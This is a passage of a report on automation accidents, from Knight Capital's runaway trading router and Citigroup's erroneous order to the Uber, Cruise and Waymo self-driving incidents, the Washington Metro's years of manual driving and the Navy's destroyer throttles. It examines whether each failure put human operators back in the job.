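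The market makers' record is less encouraging in the sudden fall of 24 August 2015. Prices dropped steeply at the opening that morning, and the new limits caused nearly 1,300 trading halts. Many New York stocks opened late while market makers looked for a price. Funds that hold baskets of shares were already trading, and without prices for all the shares inside them, some fell far below what their holdings were worth. Having people open the stocks carefully may have produced better prices for the stocks themselves, but the delay left everyone else trading without those prices, much as the exchange's slowdowns may have done in 2010.

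## What did Knight Capital's failure change?

Many firms' trading programs stopped during the flash crash so that people could check what was happening, but two years later a program at Knight Capital kept trading while people tried to work out what was wrong with it.

Knight executed orders for retail brokers and traded with its own money. It accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

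### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which did the same job and relied on a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and never tested Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without limit if anything activated it.

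In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

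Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, the old code processed 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

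### Ten million dollars a minute

Senior staff saw almost at once that large positions were building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

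The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) objects to judging the staff by what investigators learned later. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to a new fault, but it failed here because the staff did not know about the old code. A fairer criticism is that Knight gave them no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

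Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The loss did not build up evenly over the 45 minutes, because Knight still had to get rid of the shares afterwards, so the size of its positions is a better guide to how fast someone had to act. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. On average, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace Knight would have passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second.

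No person could have enforced that limit, but someone who disconnected the router after five minutes might have prevented most of the loss. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $51 million by then. That person would only have needed to know that they could stop the router without first finding the fault.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had already written a rule for this kind of failure. It adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

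The SEC concluded that financial controls had to block bad orders automatically before they reached an exchange. One commenter on the draft wanted brokers to measure exposure by completed trades, but the SEC insisted that they count orders because losses could mount too quickly. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after trades had happened and could not block anything.

The rule also gives people several duties, separate from the automatic checks (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011).

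| Requirement | Automatic or human? | At Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a preset financial limit | Automatic | No firm-wide limit could stop orders |
| Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Automatic | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Maintain supervisory procedures | Human | No second check of new code in the router, and no guidance for emergencies |
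| Review the controls at least once a year | Human | Reviews did not consider that the router might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | Human | The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Under this rule people set the limits, watch the results and answer for the system, but nobody has to place or approve an order. The human duties still matter. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. People had time to make that check before 1 August, but after trading opened at 9:30 that day, only software could have acted within a second. Bainbridge had recommended much the same division of work between people and machines.

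Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, slightly more than it had lost in an average minute of the failure, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The failure therefore led the agency to enforce an existing requirement for automatic controls.

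### Kill switches

A kill switch cuts off a firm's orders at once. Executives from brokers and exchanges generally supported the idea at an SEC meeting in October 2012, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012). But Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, wanted exchanges to have a "human discussion" with a firm in some cases before cutting it off. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA, reports that panellists also wanted time to explain unusual trading before a kill switch was used.

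This was reasonable, because an exchange that wrongly cuts off a large market maker can cause the kind of shortage of buyers that made the flash crash so severe. But the discussion takes time, and at Knight a ten-minute phone call would have cost about $100 million.

American exchanges first responded within weeks of Knight's failure. Both that failure and a data fault that shut Nasdaq down for three hours in 2013 led them to go further. Finextra's *US exchanges to deploy 'kill switches' in the wake of Nasdaq fall-over* describes their plans after the shutdown.

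Nasdaq announced a free, optional kill switch for March 2014. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2014) explains how it works. A firm sets a limit on the total value of its trades for the day and receives emails as it reaches 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of that limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, the software cancels its open orders, apart from some in auctions, and blocks new ones. To resume trading, the firm must explain to Nasdaq's staff what happened and why it is safe to continue.

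Suppose Knight had set a limit of $1 billion and sent all its orders to Nasdaq. If its positions had grown at a steady rate, the first email would have arrived within three and a half minutes, and the switch would have cut Knight off within seven. In practice the switch might have taken longer, because it counts only trades on Nasdaq and Knight's router used several trading venues.

Steinberg wanted discussion before the cut-off, but it takes place afterwards, when delay does much less harm. People then decide whether the machine may restart, but they do not trade in its place. Markets Media's *Stronger Trading Safeguards Needed* also reported a concern that firms would be reluctant to cut themselves off from the market. A voluntary switch with a very high limit offers little protection.

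### System rules and guidance on algorithms

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, which requires exchanges, large private trading venues and clearing agencies to keep their important systems reliable and secure. It did not cover brokers such as Knight. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said the agency would consider brokers separately, according to Treasury & Risk's *Upgrade to Stock Exchange Technology Rules* (2014).

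In March 2023, the SEC proposed to include certain large brokers. Virtu Financial (2023), a trading firm that by then owned what remained of Knight, objected that the Market Access Rule was enough and that customers could easily switch brokers. Knight's failure partly supports the point about switching, since some of its customers did send their orders elsewhere. But the failure also disrupted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10 per cent. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025).

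The brokerage regulator FINRA focused more directly on the people responsible for trading software. In 2015 it issued guidance on how firms should develop, test and supervise trading algorithms. Since 2017 it has required the people mainly responsible for designing these algorithms, and those who supervise that work day to day, to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. More people therefore have to understand trading rules, though their job is to build and oversee trading programs.

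FINRA's more recent guidance, *Market Access Rule*, also advises firms to train traders on when to release an order stopped by a soft block, which is a warning that a trader can override. FINRA still finds firms that exempt certain types of order from their checks. Knight had made a similar mistake. The price cap in its router did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

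### From Knight to Virtu

Knight's shares lost 75 per cent of their value in two days, and at least two financial institutions stopped trading with it, as Rexrode reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012). According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*, the SEC refused to reverse the mistaken trades. A group of investors then rescued the firm with $400 million.

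Getco, an electronic trading firm from Chicago, was one of the rescuers. It merged with Knight on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings, which had some designated market makers on the New York Stock Exchange floor but sold that business to Citadel Securities in 2016. Virtu bought KCG the following year for about $1.4 billion.

Knight had 1,418 employees in early 2012 (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). Virtu, which later took over Knight's business, had only about 150 when it listed its shares in 2015. The difference suggests that the failure left Knight's business with an owner that relied even more on software. The totals do not measure how many people executed trades, because they include programmers, managers and sales staff, and the firms did different kinds of business. By 2023 Virtu was quoting prices in over 25,000 securities, far too many for people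 to handle one by one.

There is no evidence that Knight or its successors gave the router's work back to people. Some staff handled large orders for institutions before and after the failure, but that was a separate job.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion of European shares. Because the error was human, this was doubtfully an automation accident, but it is a useful test of whether people catch mistakes when they have the authority to do so.

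The trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms. The usual tool for building the order was unavailable, so the trader used another screen and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. Because a data feed was missing, one of the value fields multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the unit price, and showed minus 58 million. The trader checked only that field and took the figure as confirmation that the order was correct.

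A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without reading them all. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which stopped part of the order. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode. One soft block was supposed to warn about the total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not calculate it.

About $190 billion of orders reached a trading algorithm. Automatic checks suspended most of them, but the algorithm kept selling the rest. Another safeguard stopped trading in a share if its price moved by 15 per cent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

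Citigroup also had people watching for such errors. One team was on leave, and its stand-in did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Staff on the same desk searched the newswires to find out why European prices were falling, unaware that their own firm was selling. Another team, whose software had filtered out most of its alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

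The trader found the error while checking a junior colleague's work. The risk system showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing fast, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. By the time the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Knight's staff had also seen an alarming position, but the Citigroup trader knew what the number should have been and which order to cancel. Citigroup's algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the day, which left more time to react.

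British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. The FCA (2024), which regulates how financial firms behave, criticised the slow monitoring, the badly designed pop-up and the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. The Prudential Regulation Authority also wanted firms to test how orders pass from one system to the next. It expected real-time monitoring to work, which may require better-trained staff as well as better alerts, but it called a hard block on the total value the "primary preventive control". Such a block stops traders from overriding the software. Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years.

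## Did serious crashes put drivers back into driverless cars?

Anyone on the pavement can see whether someone is in a car's driver's seat, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of a trading firm's work people still do.

Self-driving cars affect two groups of operators. Safety drivers sit in the car while its software drives, and take over if something goes wrong. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers compete with robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, for work. A company can put safety drivers back in its cars within weeks of a crash, but taxi drivers benefit only if the crash slows the whole industry.

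In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph with one safety driver on board. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

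The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. That was more than twice the distance it needed to stop, even with Uber's limits on braking. But the software kept changing its label for her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. It predicted an object's path from the object's label and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object, either standing still or moving along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

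The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second wait before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. It expected the safety driver to act during that second, but the car gave her no signal that the wait had begun. By the end of that second, the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and in that case the design called only for an alarm and a gentle slowdown. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

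Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

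The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the same loop 73 times. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited explain only part of her behaviour, because she was looking down long before half an hour had passed.

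Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for the logging and dropped the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show. Uber also had cameras facing its drivers. Staff seldom checked the recordings, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018.

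### Two people per car, but fewer cars

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. When Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, each car carried two people. A camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat.

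This reversed the 2017 cut in operators per car, but the total number of operators almost certainly fell. Before the crash, Uber employed 254 vehicle operators in Tempe alone, and it closed that operation in May 2018. In November 2019 it was still testing only at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, which was short enough to have room for only a few cars.

Uber also repaired the software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions, accounted for jaywalkers and braked without the one-second wait. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on as well. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

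In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of the technology, so the two-person crews lasted two years at most. Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025. Although there had been no crash, it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the software wrongly registered a side impact, and the car pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) describes two further errors, about where the woman was and where the car was. Together the errors led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency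 stop. The woman survived with serious injuries. A safety driver might not have avoided the collision, but would very probably have realised that someone was under the car.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with officials after the crash. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the findings, Cruise intended to play the full video at each meeting, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". They showed reporters an incomplete version because the company was fixated on blaming the human driver who had hit her first.

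On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One of its reasons was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. It is therefore impossible to tell what the DMV would have done about the crash alone.

Cruise then suspended operations in all its cities. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the SEC opened investigations, joining two transport regulators that were already investigating. In spring 2024 Cruise returned to Phoenix, at first with people driving by hand and then with safety drivers supervising the software. In this case, drivers did return to cars that had been running without them. This lasted until December 2024, when GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis.

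Police1 describes Cruise as a money-losing unit and reports that GM turned instead to driver-assistance systems such as Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Those systems keep a person in the driver's seat, but usually that person is the car's owner rather than a paid driver whose job was at risk.

It is hard to say how much the crash contributed to GM's exit. Liedtke (2024) wrote that it had "derailed" the company's self-driving ambitions, but that was almost eleven months before GM gave up. GM blamed the cost of expanding and the growth in competition, some of which happened while Cruise was off the road. Quinn Emanuel's report offers little help because, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out, it documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's, although GM was also the law firm's client.

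### Waymo and the newer entrants

Neither crash led regulators to put people back in other companies' cars. Arizona suspended only Uber and left in place an order, issued less than three weeks before Herzberg's death, that set terms for running cars with nobody inside. California began accepting applications to test such cars on 2 April 2018, two weeks after she died. The NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight, but none of its six recommendations would have required a second person in test cars. When the DMV suspended Cruise five years later, Google's sister company Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers.

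Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News. By November 2026, it was providing more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

| Date | Waymo's passenger service | Safety drivers on board |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Paid rides for a few hundred selected customers near Phoenix | Yes |
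| October 2020 | Rides for the general public in Phoenix | No |
| May 2024 | About 50,000 paid rides a week | No |
| April 2025 | About 250,000 paid rides a week | No |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week | No |

Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

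Newer companies have also begun offering rides without human drivers. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened a limited service in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its vehicles have no steering wheel or driver's seat, so Zoox couldn't put drivers back in them after a serious crash. Tesla moved more cautiously. Its robotaxis still had human drivers in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, but in January 2026 it began offering some rides in Austin with no staff in the car.

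Drivers returned at the firms that crashed, while their rivals kept removing them. But Uber and Cruise put drivers back into test cars, and neither was running a public taxi service when it left the business.

Remote staff change the count only slightly. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes", and people in Waymo's offices do help cars that get stuck. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026. If each took a person five minutes, an average of six people on duty at any moment could have handled them. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in the state in those months, which would have required about a thousand drivers at any moment at an average speed of 15 mph. Waymo must employ far more than six remote staff, because requests come in bursts, but even several hundred would be a large reduction from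 a thousand drivers. Many of these staff also only advise the software, so they are operators in a weak sense at most.

### Waymo's bans from the freeway

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 led regulators to pay more attention to these remote workers. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo cars at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. The DMV then announced rules to hold remote drivers and assistants to high standards, according to *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). Under the rules it adopted in 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). These rules create work for people outside the car but do not put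 a driver back in it.

California came closer to requiring drivers on freeways, where Waymo had begun to carry passengers in November 2025. By June 2026 its cars had driven into closed construction zones more than a dozen times. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). It began gradually resuming the rides in late July. On 14 August the state's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's plans for a much larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

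The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Six days later the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo then issued a second recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

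Waymo still tests on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV's order has therefore put drivers back, but only in one company's test cars on one type of road. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they were near misses rather than automation accidents as defined here. The DMV designed the restriction to be temporary, and it will end when Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

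Waymo's argument against a wider return of safety drivers is that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. Reimer warns that the software keeps changing, so data from earlier years may be of little use in judging the cars on the road today. The figure also compares Waymo's software with people driving alone, so it cannot show whether the software would do better still with an attentive safety driver. The Tempe crash illustrates how hard it is to keep a safety driver attentive.

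### Whether the crashes delayed the whole industry

If the crashes delayed driverless cars everywhere by several years, they kept many taxi drivers in work for that time. A count of safety drivers would miss this effect, which would be a far larger pause in removing human drivers than anything Uber or Cruise did.

There is some evidence that serious crashes delayed the removal of drivers. After Herzberg's death, Toyota and Nvidia temporarily suspended their own tests on public roads. Waymo said in late 2017 that the public would be riding in its driverless cars within months, but it did not open such a service to everyone until October 2020. Cruise planned to launch in 2019 and missed that date too. GM later left the robotaxi business, which removed one of Waymo's main competitors. A second large fleet would presumably have replaced more taxi drivers by now.

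But companies without a comparable crash also fell behind. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022, when Ford decided that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. Baidu, China's best-known robotaxi operator, began charging for rides with no employee in the car in August 2022, almost two years after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. If the Tempe crash had delayed American companies by years but not Chinese ones, one would expect China to have had such a service first. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese officials also read about Tempe and may have become more careful. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the missed dates is that the technology was harder to develop than companies had expected.

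The delay after the Cruise crash looks shorter. In March 2024, five months after the crash, California allowed Waymo to start a paid driverless service in Los Angeles, and Waymo's weekly rides have grown about tenfold since May 2024. The first freeway pause of 2026 gives a rough idea of how an interruption affects ridership. By Hubbard's calculation, Waymo's weekly rides in California averaged about 9 per cent less in July and August than in June, then rose by about 24 per cent in September to a record. That pause affected only freeways, and a ban from all roads would have reduced rides far more. Even so, the Cruise crash seems more likely to have held back the rest of the industry by months than by years.

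After pausing, Uber and GM both gave up developing their own robotaxis. But Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta can now book driverless Waymo cars through its app. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 300 Waymo cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta. Knight Capital's business similarly ended up with a more automated rival, although Uber has kept its customers.

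## When has an accident put people back in the job, and for how long?

Some accidents have returned work to operators for far longer than the Uber and Cruise accidents did. The Washington, D.C. Metro opened in 1976 with computers driving its trains at rush hour. After a collision in June 2009, operators drove the trains manually for more than fifteen years.

### The train that the track did not detect

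One part of Metro's train control system keeps trains apart by detecting where each train is and sending speed commands to the trains behind it. Another part, automatic train operation, drives the trains, accelerating and braking to follow those commands. An operator sits in the cab in both automatic and manual mode. In manual mode, the operator drives the train but receives the same speed commands.

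Metro detects trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through a section of rail. The wheels and axles of a train on that section short-circuit the signal, and the receiver stops picking it up. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes a circuit near Fort Totten station whose electronics produced a stray signal that resembled the real one. The receiver kept picking up a signal while a train was standing on the section, so the system treated the section as empty.

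On 22 June 2009 an operator driving by hand stopped on that section because his speed commands had dropped to zero. The train behind him, which was in automatic mode, also received a command of zero, but after 39 seconds the command returned to 55 mph. Within another 48 seconds the train had hit the stopped one, and the collision had cut power to the track. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in the moving train's cab, so its operator had probably seen the danger. She and eight other people died.

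The same fault had nearly caused two collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005. Metro's engineers then wrote a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The test would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten.

### Why manual driving lasted so long

Metro switched off automatic driving within a day of the crash, and its general manager called this a precaution until investigators knew more. Manual driving did not correct the fault they found. IEEE Spectrum's *Washington DC Metro Still On Manual Train Controls* pointed out that summer that operators driving by hand still relied on the suspect system to tell them how fast to go. An operator who was driving might notice a stopped train sooner, but the speed command on the panel would be just as wrong. Operators could also spend up to 5 hours 45 minutes at the controls without a break, under a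 contract written on the assumption that the computer would do most of the driving.

Metro spent $106 million replacing 1,700 track circuits to repair its train detection, according to Reason's *After 12 Years of False Starts, D.C. Metro Once Again Plots Return*. But automatic driving stayed off, apart from a few months on the Red Line in 2015. Greater Greater Washington's *While still working on train automation, Metro makes moves toward a new* signalling system attributes the delay largely to other problems: a passenger's death in 2015, derailments, and worn-out track that took the agency's money and attention to rebuild.

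The delay created new obstacles. Many operators who had used automatic mode in service had left the job. The departments that maintained the signals were short of staff, and newer rules to protect track workers conflicted with how Metro managed automatic trains. Metro had lost much of its experience of working with the automation, whereas Bainbridge had worried that operators would forget how to work by hand.

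The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent body that oversees the subway, also required Metro to identify the hazards and show how it would control them before switching automatic operation back on. Its *Audit of Automatic Train Control, Signals and Signal Machines Planning, Inspection, Maintenance* (2021) found that Metro had worked on the return "in fits and starts" without beginning the safety certification that Metro's own rules demanded.

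Randy Clarke, Metro's chief executive, says the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human at the controls*). Metro began manual driving because of the crash, but kept it until 2024 more because of poor maintenance and disorganisation, since it had been ready to try automatic driving again by 2015.

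### Missed platforms and shorter journeys

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024. Metro wanted to extend it to the Green Line in April 2025, but the commission refused because too many trains were overrunning stations. When a Metro train overruns, it stops partly or wholly beyond the platform, then continues to the next station without opening its doors.

WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a briefing by the authority that runs Metro, allows a rough comparison of automatic and manual driving. By 5 April, Red Line trains in automatic mode had overrun 212 times in about 674,000 stops, or once in every 3,200. Trains driven by hand had overrun 90 times. The briefing does not give their number of stops, but the systemwide total implies about 3.6 million, or one overrun in every 40,000. Trains in automatic mode therefore overran about twelve times as often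 as trains driven by hand. That ratio fell to about four in the last three weeks of the period, after Metro changed its procedures.

Metro argued that a train running past the platform was an inconvenience and that, as far as it knew, no comparable agency counted such overruns as safety events. The commission was concerned about the rare occasions when an overrunning train might hit track workers, or when passengers might be unable to get out onto the platform in an emergency (WMSC, 2026).

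Metro's stronger argument was that hand-driven trains had passed red signals, which can lead to a collision, three times since December, and automatic trains never had. So few automatic trains were running that the difference could easily have been luck. The argument looks much more convincing now, because WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reports no such cases in automatic mode in the year after it returned to every line. Hand-driven trains would have had about ten in that time at the earlier rate. The computer therefore seems to be better than people at stopping for red signals, although people seem to be better at stopping in the right place.

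The commission approved automated driving on the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025, after Metro began updating the software on its newest cars. Those lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025). The remaining lines followed on 15 June, and overruns rose again. A year later Metro was averaging 7.5 a day. In 2019, when people did all the driving, Metro had at least 55 by early December, according to WTOP's *More delays for smoother rides on Metro* (2019), and the commission considered even that too many. Some of the increase may come from better recording, since hand-driven trains had nearly one a day in early 2025.

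Passengers' journeys became shorter under automatic operation. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver lines* (2025) puts the time saved on a full trip at eight minutes for the Red Line, which used to take 70 minutes, about three minutes for the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and one or two minutes for the others. By June 2026, the average passenger's trip had fallen from 25 minutes to 23.5, and the cost of running a train for a mile had fallen from $13.25 to $12.38. These gains were not all due to automation, because Metro also restored the system's original top speeds, up to 75 mph, at about the same time.

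### The operator's place in the cab

Operators still sit in the cab, watch the track and close the doors. They drive by hand in bad weather, when workers are on the track, and when trains in both directions share a single track. Outside the yards, they now practise driving by hand mostly when conditions are already difficult.

Metro wants to go further, and in April 2026 its board unanimously endorsed a plan to modernise the Red Line with new signalling and platform doors, setting aside $913 million. WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) lists human error and operators' uneven braking among the problems to solve. McMurray reports that trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033. In *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (Ryan, 2026), the operators' union called the plan premature while the system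 needed about $15 billion of repairs. John Samuelsen, who leads the national Transport Workers Union, asks who would help passengers leave a train stranded beside an electrified rail.

In December 2025 Metro also cut its control room staffing, from two controllers to one at the desk that covers the western end of the Orange and Silver lines. The commission approved the change the same year its own auditors found that Metro had too few controllers.

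Metro's return to manual driving turned out to be a pause in automation, though in 2020 it could reasonably have been called a reversal. By then, manual driving had outlasted the investigation and the arrival of a new generation of railcars in 2015. The number of operators in each cab never changed.

### Physical throttles on destroyers

Two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017. Seven sailors died on the USS *Fitzgerald* off Japan in June, and ten on the USS *John S. McCain* near Singapore in August. Automation had little to do with the first collision, which Navy investigators blamed on a tired and poorly trained watch team that failed to keep track of nearby ships and did not call the captain.

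Sailors on the *McCain* steered the ship and set its speed with touchscreens. In a crowded shipping lane, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next console. The crew unknowingly moved the steering to that console as well, and the helmsman reported that he had lost control of the rudder. The screen was controlling the ship's two propellers separately, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker.

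The steering had worked throughout. In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the collision on the Navy's weak oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and poor procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's mistakes more likely. This was an automation accident only in the sense that the crew lost track of which console controlled what.

The Navy asked its crews what they wanted, and many asked for physical throttles. In August 2019 it announced that it would put them back on destroyers that had the touchscreen system, starting the next year. There is no sign that it has since reversed that decision. Sailors had always decided how fast the ship should go, so the throttles gave them a more reliable way to use authority they already had. New officers also got more time in ship-handling simulators, and the Navy now tests their skills at several points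 in their careers.

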